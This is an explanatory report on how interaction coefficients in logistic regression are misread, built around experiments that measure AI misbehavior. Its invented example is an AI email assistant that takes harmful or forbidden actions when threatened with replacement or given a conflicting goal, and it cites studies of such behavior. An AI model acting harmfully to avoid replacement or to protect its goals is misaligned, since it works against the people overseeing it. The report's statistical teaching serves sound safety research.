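# Interaction coefficients in logistic regression and how they are misread in experiments on AI misbehavior

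## Scenario experiments and the logistic regression used to analyse them

Logistic regression is a statistical method for relating a yes/no outcome to the conditions under which it occurs. AI safety researchers use it to find out what makes an AI model (here always a language model) misbehave. They place the model in an artificial scenario, switch features of the scenario on and off, record whether the model does something harmful or forbidden, and fit the regression equation to the results. Often they also want to know whether one feature strengthens the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction. They usually look for one in the coefficient on the product of the two features. That coefficient is easy to misread because logistic regression does not measure effects in percentage points.

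### How a scenario experiment works

Suppose an AI model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The experimenter chooses whether the inbox contains a message announcing that a newer system will replace the assistant, and whether the company's plans clash with the goal in the assistant's instructions. Features of the test scenario that the experimenter sets are called scenario factors. Each combination of factor settings is a cell, and each cell has its own misbehavior rate.

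Two on/off factors give four cells, and ten give 1,024. With few factors, experimenters can run every cell, which makes the design "fully crossed". With many, they can set each factor at random, independently of the others. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this with twelve factors at the UK AI Security Institute, in *Propensity Inference*. Either way, the threat appears both with and without the goal conflict, so experimenters can detect an interaction between the two. An experimenter who changes one factor at a time from a baseline, resetting each before changing the next, never runs the cell with both factors on, and so cannot learn whether one changes the effect of the other.

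Each cell also needs many runs. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to misbehavior on one run and not on the next. If the true rate of misbehavior is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is about 9 percentage points with 20 runs and under 3 with 200. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), an experiment on how stable the choices of AI agents are, uses 3,500 runs per AI model for each of its three scenarios. Its main condition crosses five wordings of a scenario with five levels of stakes and runs each of the 25 resulting cells 100 times. Two further conditions add 50 cells, with only 20 runs each because the analysis pools those cells.

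Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single rate. Ding (2024) explains in the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* that an interaction between two on/off factors combines the averages of four cells, so its variance is the sum of their four variances. One cell with few samples can therefore make the estimate imprecise, however large the whole experiment is.

A judge, usually a second AI model, then reads each transcript and codes the run as a yes or a no. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had a judge sort runs into three groups: the AI model took the harmful action, refused it, or did neither. In their most realistic setting, where the AI model had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox, it took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs and neither took nor refused it in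 84%. A yes/no outcome merges that 84% with the refusals, so a "no" doesn't necessarily mean the AI model behaved well. The judge also makes mistakes; when one of the researchers checked 30 of these labels by hand, 25 agreed.

### The example: a threat and a goal conflict

The following experiment is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It crosses two factors, a threat of replacement and a goal conflict, with 200 runs in each of the four cells.

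| | No goal conflict | Goal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2% (4 of 200) | 20% (40 of 200) |
| Threat of replacement | 8% (16 of 200) | 40% (80 of 200) |
| Change when the threat is switched on | +6 points | +20 points |

The bottom row shows two first differences. A first difference is the change in the misbehavior rate, in percentage points, when one factor is switched on and the other is held fixed. Without a goal conflict, the threat raises the rate from 2% to 8%, a first difference of 6 points. With a goal conflict, it raises the rate from 20% to 40%, a first difference of 20 points.

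The second difference is the difference between those two numbers, 20 − 6 = 14, and it measures the interaction in percentage points. It is the same whichever factor one starts from, since the goal conflict adds 18 points without the threat and 32 points with it, and 32 − 18 = 14. So one cannot tell from the second difference which factor strengthens the other. A researcher who says that the conflict amplifies the threat, and not the other way round, is relying on their own idea of the mechanism, because the table supports both readings equally.

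### Odds, log odds and odds ratios

Researchers could stop at a table this small, but with more factors they want an equation that predicts the rate in any cell. The simplest equation adds a fixed number of percentage points for each factor, so it can predict rates above 100% or below 0%. For example, adding 20 points to a cell at 90% would give 110%. Logistic regression avoids this by adding effects on a scale with no upper or lower limit.

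The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p). At a misbehavior rate of 20%, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one misbehaving run for every four that behave. At 50% the odds are 1, and at 80% they are 4. Odds cannot be negative, but they have no upper limit. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds and have no limit in either direction. They are −1.386 at a rate of 20%, 0 at 50%, and +1.386 at 80%. The formula e^z/(1 + e^z) converts log odds z back to a probability, which is always between 0 and 1.

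For the four cells of the example:

| Cell | Rate | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 2% | 0.0204 | −3.892 |
| Threat only | 8% | 0.0870 | −2.442 |
| Goal conflict only | 20% | 0.2500 | −1.386 |
| Both | 40% | 0.6667 | −0.405 |

An odds ratio is the odds under one setting divided by the odds under another. The odds ratio for the threat is about 4.26 (0.0870/0.0204) without a goal conflict and about 2.67 (0.6667/0.2500) with one.

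An odds ratio is a ratio of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the rate of misbehavior, but people often read it as a ratio of rates. The two ratios are nearly equal when misbehavior is rare, because 1 − p is then close to 1. For example, an increase from 2% to 8% multiplies the rate by 4 and the odds by 4.26. The ratios differ more at higher rates. An increase from 20% to 40% doubles the rate but multiplies the odds by 2.67.

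### The equation and its four coefficients

Write *threat* for a variable that is 1 when the AI model faces replacement and 0 when it does not, and *conflict* for the same kind of variable for the goal conflict. The regression is then

log odds of misbehavior = b₀ + b₁ × threat + b₂ × conflict + b₃ × (threat × conflict)

The last term is b₃ times the product of the two variables. This product equals 1 only when both factors are on, so b₃ enters the sum in only one of the four cells. The example's rates give the following coefficients.

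- b₀ = −3.892. This is the log odds in the baseline cell, where both variables are 0. Its exponential, 0.0204, is the baseline odds.
- b₁ = 1.450. This is the change in log odds from the threat *when there is no goal conflict*. Its exponential is 4.26, the first of the two odds ratios above.
- b₂ = 2.506. This is the change in log odds from the goal conflict when there is no threat. Its exponential is 12.25.
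- b₃ = −0.469. This is the interaction coefficient: how much the threat's effect on the log odds changes when the goal conflict is also present. Its exponential is 0.63, which is 2.67 divided by 4.26.

Two of these coefficients are easy to misread. Because the regression includes a product term, b₁ is the effect of the threat only in runs without a goal conflict. In runs with a goal conflict, the threat's effect is b₁ + b₃ = 0.981, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.67. b₁ can be mistaken for the effect of the threat in every cell, which it would be if the regression had no product term.

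The other mistake concerns b₃, the interaction coefficient. Statistical software can print the exponential of every coefficient in one column, and UCLA OARC, a research computing office at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes in its teaching material that many people call the whole column odds ratios. However, the exponential of the constant is an odds, and the exponential of the interaction coefficient is a ratio of two odds ratios. A value of 0.63 for this ratio means that the threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by a smaller number when the goal conflict is present than when it is absent. It does not mean that having both factors on lowers the odds, which in the example are highest with both on.

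All of this assumes that "off" is coded as 0 and "on" as 1. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) fits logistic regressions with product terms to the answers of AI models, but codes each factor as −1 or +1. This coding changes the coefficients but not the fitted rates. The coefficient on a single factor becomes half its average effect on the log odds across the two settings of the other factor, so the threat coefficient in the example is 0.608 instead of 1.450. The interaction coefficient shrinks to a quarter of its size, from −0.469 to −0.117. A reader who takes the exponential of −0.117 gets 0.89 and may conclude that the two odds ratios are nearly equal, when one is 2.67 and the other 4.26. Readers therefore need to know how the factors were coded before they interpret any coefficient. The rest of this report uses 0/1 coding.

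### Why the regression fits the table exactly

In the 2×2 case, the regression has four coefficients for four cells, so it can match every rate. A poor fit therefore cannot explain an apparent disagreement between the regression and the table of rates.

The standard way to estimate the coefficients is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable. Ding shows that the estimates must satisfy one condition for each coefficient. In the example, the four conditions are that the regression must predict the observed number of misbehaving runs among all runs (140), runs with the threat (96), runs with the goal conflict (120) and runs with both (80).

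The last condition fixes the cell with both factors at 80 of 200, or 40%. Subtracting those 80 from the 96 leaves 16 for the threat alone, or 8%, and subtracting them from the 120 leaves 40 for the goal conflict alone, or 20%. Subtracting all three counts from the 140 leaves 4 for the baseline cell, or 2%. These rates match the table exactly. As a check, the coefficients for the cell with both factors add up to −3.892 + 1.450 + 2.506 − 0.469 = −0.405, which is the log odds of a 40% rate.

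The argument holds only if every cell has at least one misbehaving run and one well-behaved run, since a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log odds. The regression must also include the product term. Without that term it has three coefficients for four cells, and its best fit here gives rates of 2.7%, 7.3%, 19.3% and 40.7%. Regressions for larger experiments usually have fewer coefficients than cells too. The one in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* has ten coefficients for 32 cells, formed by five factors with two levels each, so it can't reproduce all the differences between cells.

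An ordinary linear regression with the same product term also reproduces the four rates exactly. Ding derives its coefficients directly from the cell averages. In the example they are 2 points for the baseline, 6 for the threat, 18 for the goal conflict and 14 for the product term, which is the second difference. The interaction is therefore +14 points in the linear regression but −0.469 in the logistic regression, so even the signs are opposed. Because both regressions already fit the four rates exactly, neither more runs nor a better-fitting equation would resolve the difference, which comes only from the scale on which each regression compares the threat's two effects.

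Researchers in other fields have long made this mistake. In *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, Mize (2019) warned sociologists that many analyses combining interactions with nonlinear effects, which logistic regression has on the probability scale, fail to test or interpret them properly. Experiments on AI misbehavior now raise the same kind of question. Jaipersaud and Creager paired 14 goals with 18 harms and asked whether, on the log-odds scale, the effect of a goal depends on the harm that the AI model must commit to protect that goal. In the invented experiment, the question is whether the threat matters more when there is a goal conflict.

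## Why the interaction coefficient and the interaction in rates can disagree

In the invented experiment, the threat of replacement raises the misbehavior rate by 14 points more when there is a goal conflict, yet the interaction coefficient is negative. Two economists, Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, explained how this can happen. They showed that the interaction in rates can differ in size and even in sign from what the coefficient suggests, and that standard software does not report its statistical significance. A year later Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, gave the formulas in full, along with a program to calculate them. (Probit regression works like logistic regression but uses a slightly different S-shaped curve, and the same problem arises there.)

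### The formula for two continuous variables

The algebra is shortest for continuous variables, so suppose for now that x₁ measures the strength of the threat and x₂ the severity of the goal conflict. The log odds of misbehavior are u = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂, and the misbehavior rate is p = e^u/(1 + e^u).

A slightly stronger threat affects the rate in two steps. It changes the log odds by b₁ + b₃x₂ per unit of x₁, since x₁ appears both on its own and in the product term. The change in log odds then changes the rate by p(1 − p) per unit, which is the slope of the logistic curve. That slope is 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only about 0.02 at a rate of 2%. Multiplying the two gives the effect of x₁ on the rate:

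(b₁ + b₃x₂) × p(1 − p)

The interaction in rates is the amount by which this effect changes as x₂ increases. Increasing x₂ changes the bracket directly, but it also changes p. The product rule of calculus therefore gives a sum of two parts, known as the cross-derivative:

b₃ × p(1 − p) + (b₁ + b₃x₂) × (b₂ + b₃x₁) × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

According to Norton and colleagues, most applied researchers mistake the part before the plus sign for the whole interaction. That part always has the same sign as b₃. The part after the plus sign depends on the effects of the two variables and on the rate. It depends on the rate because it includes the factor 1 − 2p, which is positive below a rate of 50%, zero at 50% and negative above it.

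When both variables make misbehavior more likely, the term after the plus sign is positive at rates below 50%. If b₃ is negative but this term is larger in size than b₃ × p(1 − p), the interaction in rates is positive despite the negative coefficient. At a rate of exactly 50%, the term is zero and the interaction in rates is b₃/4.

### The formula for two on/off factors

An on/off factor cannot increase by a tiny amount, so differences take the place of derivatives. Write F(u) for e^u/(1 + e^u), the function that turns log odds into a rate. The four cells then have the rates F(b₀), F(b₀ + b₁), F(b₀ + b₂) and F(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃), and the interaction in rates is

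F(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − F(b₀ + b₁) − F(b₀ + b₂) + F(b₀)

Norton and colleagues call this second difference the double difference. In the example it is 40 − 8 − 20 + 2 = 14 points. If one variable is continuous and the other is on/off, the interaction is the slope of the rate against the continuous variable when the on/off variable is on, minus that slope when it is off.

The interaction coefficient combines the same four cells in the same way, but in log odds: −0.405 + 2.442 + 1.386 − 3.892 = −0.469. Its exponential is a ratio of odds ratios because subtracting log odds amounts to dividing odds. Without a goal conflict, the odds ratio for the threat is

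e^(b₀ + b₁) / e^(b₀) = e^(b₁)

With a goal conflict, it is

e^(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃) / e^(b₀ + b₂) = e^(b₁ + b₃)

Dividing this by e^(b₁) leaves e^(b₃), which is 0.63 in the example.

The second difference can be positive even when the ratio is below 1, because a smaller multiplier can still add more percentage points when it is applied to a larger starting rate. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* (Shiroshita, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example from medicine, in which the multipliers are equal. A treatment raises the success rate from 4% to 8% in one group of patients and from 8% to 16% in another. It doubles the rate in both groups, so there is no interaction in ratios, but it adds 4 points in one group and 8 in the other.

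### Four implications

Norton and colleagues draw four conclusions from the formulas.

- The interaction in rates can be nonzero even when b₃ is zero. If the rate with both factors on were 51.6% instead of 40%, b₃ would be zero but the second difference would be 25.6 points.
- A significance test on b₃ does not test the interaction in rates. The researcher has to calculate the whole second difference and test that, using its own standard error.
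- The interaction in rates depends on the values of all the other variables in the regression, because they all affect p. In a linear regression it would be the same everywhere.
- The interaction in rates can be positive for some values of those variables and negative for others, although b₃ has only one sign.

Adding a third factor to the invented experiment illustrates the last two points. Suppose the experimenter sometimes adds an instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, which raises the log odds by 2 in every cell. The rates of 2%, 8%, 20% and 40% become 13.1%, 39.1%, 64.9% and 83.1%. The interaction coefficient is still −0.469, but the threat now adds 26.0 points without a goal conflict and only 18.2 with one, so the second difference is −7.8 points instead of +14.

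The average of these two numbers is about +3, which describes neither situation. Simonsohn (2017) recounts in *Interactions in Logit Regressions* that the econometrician William Greene objected to such averages and suggested plotting all the values instead.

Norton and colleagues found such variation in survey data on 12,365 American adults, two thirds of whom had visited a doctor's office during 2000. One of their regressions for the probability of a visit included the product of age and years of education, which had a negative and significant coefficient (z = −2.66). The interaction in probability was negative for everyone whose predicted probability of a visit was around 80%, and it was mostly significant. Among people with a predicted probability around 20%, it was positive for half and negative for half, and seldom significant.

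They also fitted a probit regression with the product of two on/off variables, being male and being uninsured. This time the coefficient on the product was not significant, but the second difference ranged from −5.8 to +8.3 points, depending on people's other characteristics, and was significant for many people. A reader used to linear regression would wrongly conclude from the coefficient that there was no interaction.

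### Why the signs differ in the example

An interaction is a departure from what the two factors would do together if their effects added up. Its sign therefore depends on the rate expected when both factors are on, and the log-odds and probability scales give different expected rates.

The baseline misbehavior rate is 2%. The threat alone adds 6 percentage points and the goal conflict alone adds 18, so if the effects were additive in points, the rate with both would be 26%. In log odds, the baseline is −3.892, the threat adds 1.450 and the goal conflict adds 2.506. These sum to about 0.06, so if the effects were additive in log odds, the rate with both would be 51.6%. The observed rate is 40%, which is above 26% and below 51.6%, so the interaction is positive in percentage points and negative in log odds.

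The same is true of any rate between 26% and 51.6%. The table below keeps the other three cells fixed and varies the rate with both factors on.

| Rate with both factors on | Second difference | Interaction coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6 points | −1.45 |
| 26% | 0 | −1.11 |
| 40% (observed) | +14 points | −0.47 |
| 51.6% | +25.6 points | 0 |
| 60% | +34 points | +0.34 |

The two measures agree in sign only if the rate with both the threat and the goal conflict present is below 26% or above 51.6%. These are the rates predicted if there were no interaction on one scale or the other. They are far apart because the threat and the goal conflict both have large effects on the log odds. If either factor had no effect on its own, the two predictions would be the same and the signs could not differ.

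Removing the product term changes the calculated rate in the cell with both factors from 40% to 51.6%. The difference, 40 − 51.6 = −11.6 points, has the same sign as the interaction coefficient but is not the second difference. It measures how far the cell departs from additivity in log odds, expressed in points. Some economists want this number. In *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models* (2012), Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd discuss studies that compare a treated group with an untreated one before and after a policy change. They report that Patrick Puhani showed that the policy's effect on the treated group in such studies is the difference due to the product term alone. A researcher who asks whether a threat raises the misbehavior rate by more points under a goal conflict still needs the second difference.

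### The mirror image at high rates

The signs can also differ the other way round, typically when misbehavior is already common. Suppose that a different AI model gives these rates:

| | No goal conflict | Goal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 60% | 92% |
| Threat of replacement | 80% | 98% |
| Change when the threat is switched on | +20 points | +6 points |

The threat now adds 20 points to the rate without a goal conflict and 6 points with one, so the second difference is 6 − 20 = −14 points. The odds ratio for the threat is 2.67 without a goal conflict and 4.26 with one, so the ratio of odds ratios is 1.60 and the interaction coefficient is +0.469. A researcher who looked only at the coefficient would conclude that the goal conflict strengthens the threat's effect, although the threat adds fewer points when the conflict is present.

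If the effects were additive in percentage points, the rate with both factors would be 60 + 20 + 32 = 112%, which is impossible. The second difference therefore has to be negative, whatever the AI model does when both factors are present. If the effects were additive in log odds, the rate would be 96.8%. The observed rate is slightly higher, at 98%, so the interaction coefficient is positive. In a similar example from Simonsohn, the probability of buying a house depends on how much the buyer likes it and how good an investment it is. The interaction coefficient is +0.25, but for a house that is a good investment, the interaction in the probability of buying is −8 percentage points.

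### The standard error of a second difference

The two measures of interaction also have different standard errors. The variance of a cell's log odds is approximately 1 divided by the number of misbehaving runs, plus 1 divided by the number of well-behaved runs. In a 2×2 table, the variance of the interaction coefficient is the sum of these variances over the four cells. This sum is 0.375 in the original example, which gives a standard error of 0.61. The coefficient of −0.47 is therefore only 0.77 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.44).

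The standard error of the second difference is harder to calculate because the second difference is a curved function of the coefficients. Ai and Norton derived it with the delta method, which replaces the curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the estimate. In the cell with the threat alone, for example, the log odds are −2.442 with a standard error of 0.261. The slope of the logistic curve at a rate of 8% is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so the standard error of the rate is about 0.0736 × 0.261 = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

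For the second difference, the same idea takes four steps.

1. Fit the regression and save the covariance matrix of its coefficients. This matrix contains the variance of each coefficient and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far their errors move together.
2. Work out how much the second difference changes when each coefficient changes slightly. The slopes p(1 − p) in the four cells are 0.0196 (neither factor), 0.0736 (threat only), 0.16 (goal conflict only) and 0.24 (both). A change in b₃ affects only the cell with both factors, so its slope is 0.24. A change in b₁ affects both cells with the threat, which enter the second difference with opposite signs, so its slope is 0.24 − 0.0736 = 0.1664. By the same reasoning, the slope is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 for b₂ and 0.24 − 0.0736 − 0.16 + 0.0196 = 0.026 for b₀.
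3. For every pair of coefficients, multiply the two slopes by the covariance, and add up the results. Each coefficient also pairs with itself, in which case the covariance is its variance. With four coefficients there are 16 products, and their sum is 0.002466.
4. Take the square root. This gives 0.0497, or 5.0 points.

The second difference of 14 points is therefore 2.8 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.005), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 24 points. The covariances in step 3 are essential because using only the four standard errors printed next to the coefficients would give a standard error of 18 points instead of 5.

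In a 2×2 table, one can check the result by adding the variances of the four rates, p(1 − p)/200 for each cell, which also gives 0.002466. This shortcut fails when the regression has fewer coefficients than cells, because the cells then share coefficients and their predicted rates are no longer independent. Mize mentions bootstrapping, which refits the regression to many resampled datasets, and simulation as alternatives to the delta method. Either is a sensible check when a cell has as few misbehaving runs as the baseline here.

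### Why one test is significant and the other is not

The same 800 runs give a p-value of 0.44 for the interaction coefficient and 0.005 for the second difference because the two tests compare the observed 40% with different predictions. The test on the second difference uses the prediction that assumes effects add in percentage points, which is 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 33%. The test on the interaction coefficient uses the prediction that assumes effects add in log odds, which is 51.6%, with an interval of about 25% to 77%. The observed 40% is above the first interval but well inside the second, which is much wider.

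The interval is so wide because only 4 of the 200 runs in the baseline cell misbehaved. That cell contributes 4% of the variance of the second difference but more than two thirds of the variance of the interaction coefficient. If the judge had coded 8 of those runs as misbehavior instead of 4, the second difference would have risen from 14 to 16 points, and the interaction coefficient would have gone from −0.47 to +0.25. In experiments on rare misbehavior, how the judge codes a few borderline transcripts can change the sign of the coefficient.

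The p-value of 0.44 is also not evidence that the threat has the same odds ratio with and without a goal conflict. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of odds ratios runs from 0.19 to 2.08, so the data are compatible with a large interaction in either direction on the odds-ratio scale.

Karaca-Mandic and colleagues found the same combination of results in a fictitious practice dataset of 3,000 people supplied with the statistics program Stata. The coefficient on the product of age and being female was negative and not significant (z = −0.80). Yet each year of age raised the probability of the outcome by 1.38 percentage points for women and 0.97 points for men. The difference of 0.41 points was positive and generally significant. They point out that the test on the coefficient can still be used to check whether adding the product term improves the fit of the regression.

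The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose an experiment with 400 runs per cell gives a misbehavior rate of 1% with neither factor, 21% with the threat alone, 21% with the goal conflict alone and 41% with both. The threat adds 20 points whether or not there is a goal conflict, so the second difference is zero. However, the odds ratio for the threat is 26.3 without a goal conflict and 2.6 with one. The interaction coefficient is −2.31, with a standard error of 0.54 (z ≈ −4.3, p ≈ 0.00002).

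A researcher who reads only the coefficient would report very strong evidence that the goal conflict weakens the effect of the threat. There is no sign of this in percentage points, but the standard error of the second difference is 3.8 points, so the data are still compatible with an interaction of up to about 7 points in either direction.

Mize produced both mismatches with simulated datasets of 2,000 observations each. In one, the interaction coefficient was close to zero (p = 0.84), but the effect of a continuous variable on the probability depended heavily on an on/off variable. In the other, the coefficient was significant, but the effect was between 0.2 and 0.3 points per unit at both settings of the on/off variable. Mize then calculated the effects from the same two regressions at different values of the continuous variable, and both findings reversed. The coefficients had not changed,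 so a reader could not have used them to work out which finding applied at which values.

### How common the misreading is

Reviews of published research in three fields suggest that nearly all researchers read the coefficient as if it came from a linear regression. Norton and colleagues report that Ai and Norton found 72 economics articles using interaction terms in nonlinear regressions, published in 13 journals from 1980 onwards, and that in none of them was the coefficient interpreted correctly.

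Mize did a similar count of 53 sociology articles that the *American Sociological Review* published between 2004 and 2016. Fifty of them judged an interaction's significance by the coefficient alone. Fewer than half reported any predicted probabilities, which readers need to work out the direction or size of the interaction in rates. In 2018, the journal's editors told authors to stop drawing conclusions about significance from the coefficient and declared the matter settled.

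A more recent count found the same problem in medicine. Shiroshita and colleagues examined randomized trials published in ten leading medical journals in 2021. Of the 41 articles that tested for interactions with a nonlinear regression, at least 39 treated the interaction coefficient as a direct measure of how the treatment effect varied between patients. The other two did not describe their methods clearly enough to tell.

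These counts do not show how many published conclusions were wrong. The coefficient and the second difference often agree, and Shiroshita and colleagues say they could not check whether a correct analysis would have changed the direction of any result, because they lacked data on individual patients.

The counts also depend on the rate being the quantity of interest. Mize says explicitly that his recommendations are for researchers who want to know about probabilities rather than odds or log odds. A sociologist who tested the interaction coefficient to compare odds ratios made no mistake but would still be among the 50. For this reason, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues distinguish the scale on which researchers estimate a regression from the scale that interests them. Logistic regression is always estimated on the log-odds scale, but researchers have to choose the scale that interests them.

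## Interactions that come from floors and ceilings

A misbehavior rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so in a logistic regression the same change in log odds moves the rate less near either limit. If a threat of replacement multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 4, it raises a rate of 50% to 80%, but a rate of 1% only to 3.9% and a rate of 99% only to 99.7%. Political scientists call this shrinking of percentage-point effects "compression."

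Because rates are compressed near 0% and 100%, an interaction in rates can appear even when b₃ is zero. For example, if a goal conflict moves the rate away from the floor, a threat can raise it by more percentage points than it would without the conflict.

### Second differences without a product term

If a researcher leaves the product term out of the regression, the threat adds b₁ to the log odds in every run. When the log odds start at u, the threat changes the rate by F(u + b₁) − F(u), where F turns log odds into a rate. Because the logistic curve is steepest at log odds of zero, this change is largest when the step from u to u + b₁ is centered on zero, and it shrinks as the step moves away in either direction.

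The goal conflict moves the starting point from b₀ to b₀ + b₂, which normally changes the threat's effect in percentage points. If both factors matter, the effect stays the same only when the two steps lie at equal distances on either side of zero. This happens when 2b₀ + b₁ + b₂ = 0, so the rate with neither factor and the rate with both add up to 100%. For example, if the four rates are 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%, each factor multiplies the odds by 4 and adds 30 points whether or not the other is present. In every other case where both factors matter, a regression with no product term implies a nonzero second difference.

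Simonsohn calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from the shape of the curve, and "conceptual" if one variable really changes the influence of another. He illustrates the mechanical kind with the house buyer again, but without a product term, so the log odds of buying are x₁ (liking) + x₂ (investment value). Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 15 points to the probability of buying when x₂ is −2, and 23 points when x₂ is −1. The mechanical interaction is therefore +8 points, and it becomes −8 at higher values of x₂. Between x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 0 it is zero, because the effect of x₁ is 23 points at both values, by symmetry around a probability of 50%, although Simonsohn writes that every mechanical interaction in a logit regression differs from zero.

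In these terms, the second difference of 14 points in the invented experiment is the sum of a mechanical part of 25.6 points and a conceptual part of −11.6 points.

But this split depends on which curve is used. If the effects were additive on the probit scale, the expected rate with both factors would be about 42% instead of 51.6%, and the conceptual part would be about −2 points instead of −11.6. A researcher who calls an interaction mechanical is therefore assuming that the chosen curve is correct.

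Compression can also give an interaction opposite signs in linear and logistic regression, even when both results are highly significant. In *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes*, the sociologist Jeremy Freese analyzed the political donations of 46,510 professors. Men were more likely than women to be Republican donors, and both sexes were more likely to be Republican donors in congressional districts that leaned Republican. Each extra point of Republican lean raised the probability by 0.22 percentage points for men and 0.13 for women, but it raised the log odds by 0.028 for men and 0.039 for women. The coefficient on the product of sex and district lean was therefore positive in the linear regression and negative in the logistic one, with p < 0.001 in both. The signs differed because women's rates were closer to zero, where a given change in log odds produces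 a smaller change in probability.

### The dispute over the product term

Political scientists disagree about whether a researcher who expects compression needs a product term. Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010), in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, showed that a significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for two variables to interact meaningfully in their effect on a probability. They concluded that researchers who expect an interaction from compression alone can leave the term out and calculate the second difference from the other coefficients. If the logistic curve is correct and the effects add in log odds, including the term only makes the estimate noisier.

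Rainey (2015), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, objects that the researcher may be wrong to expect compression, and that if so, a regression without the product term is biased toward finding an interaction. In such a regression, the effects of two factors cannot add up in percentage points, except in the symmetric case.

The earlier example, with rates of 1%, 21%, 21% and 41%, shows the size of this bias. The second difference in those rates is zero. Without a product term, the best-fitting logistic regression gives rates of 4.9%, 17.1%, 17.1% and 44.9%, so the threat appears to add about 12 points without a goal conflict and 28 with one. The fitted second difference is 15.7 points with a standard error of 2.1, which a researcher would report as overwhelming evidence for an interaction that is absent from the data.

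To test the problem, Rainey simulated data with no true interaction in probabilities. The *Online Appendix for "Compression and Conditional Effects"* describes one simulation of a rare event whose probability was 0.04 + 0.04X − 0.02Z, so it always lay between 2% and 8%. Regressions without a product term were biased toward finding an interaction. Adding the term removed nearly all of the bias, except in samples of around 100,000, where it still removed much of it. Rainey also generated random curved relationships without interactions, with sample sizes from 500 to 100,000 and a median of 1,614. The product term removed most of the bias in these simulations too.

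Some bias remains in these simulations because a logistic curve cannot exactly fit every relationship with a continuous variable. This problem does not occur in a 2×2 table, which a logistic regression with a product term fits exactly, but it can occur in larger experiments.

Including the product term somewhat reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real interaction. Rainey measured this loss by simulating data in which the logistic regression without a product term was correct, so Berry and colleagues' advice should do best. He generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of effect sizes and sample size, with true second differences between −2 and −21 points. The term reduced power dramatically when the interaction was only −2 points, especially with samples of around 1,000. The loss was slight for larger interactions in larger samples. Rainey argues that researchers should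 hold false positives to about 5% before trying to maximize power, because readers expect strong evidence for a reported interaction.

Rainey analyzed 39,996 observations of pairs of countries to test the hypothesis that distance between two countries reduces the probability of conflict less when the countries are more democratic. Without a product term, the model leads to this conclusion whenever the coefficients on democracy and distance are both negative, without a separate test of the interaction, because conflict is rare and both variables push its probability closer to zero. He recommends including the term even though its coefficient was not significant (0.004, standard error 0.004) and the BIC, a standard measure of fit, was slightly worse with it.

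Freese gives a case with far more data in *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*. He used records of 563,089 traffic stops in San Francisco to study whether the police searched the vehicle, with regressions that also included the driver's age and the time of day. With a product term, the search rate was 4.4 points higher for Black women than for other women and 10.4 points higher for Black men than for other men. Here is the second difference from both regressions:

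| | Second difference | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the product term | 6.0 points | 0.22 | 27.7 |
| Without the product term | 4.8 points | 0.11 | 44.3 |

The regression without the interaction term gives a smaller interaction but a larger z-value. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 5.0 points, below the other regression's interval of 5.6 to 6.4. The interval is narrower because the regression assumes that the interaction coefficient is exactly zero. This assumption is inconsistent with the data (the coefficient is 0.219, with z = 6.15). Freese therefore concludes that a test for interaction in probabilities needs the interaction term. Without it, any sufficiently large sample would appear to show an interaction when the groups' baseline rates differ.

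Whether the model includes a product term can matter more when the interaction is small. The course slides *Interaction* use data on 2,000 people to estimate how education and income affect voting. Moving both variables from their lower to their upper quartile gives a second difference of −2.5 points without the product term and −1.3 points with it.

Berry and colleagues' advice is defensible if a researcher has good reason to believe in the logistic curve. But Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2016), in *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes*, later examined cases where theory is too weak to dictate a particular curve, which they believe are very common. They found that in such cases many regressions of numerous types, including logit and probit, give overconfident estimates of the interaction. An experimenter who uses logistic regression only because misbehavior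 is a yes/no outcome is in this situation, so it is safer to include the product term and accept the loss of power.

### Which interactions depend on the scale

Including the product term does not show whether an interaction would remain on another scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, but they save different amounts of time, even though travel time can be calculated from speed and speed from travel time.

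An interaction is removable if it disappears under some change of the outcome scale that stretches or squeezes the gaps between rates but keeps their order. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, introduced many psychologists to this idea. Memory researchers measured the proportion of correct responses but wanted to draw conclusions about the quality of stored information, and they rarely knew the curve that connected the two. Loftus showed that without knowing this curve, they could draw firm conclusions only from crossover interactions. In a crossover interaction, a factor raises the rate in one condition and lowers it in the other, though Loftus also counted cases in which the factor has an effect in only one condition.

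These three tables of true rates illustrate the possibilities:

| Pattern | Neither factor | Threat only | Goal conflict only | Both | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
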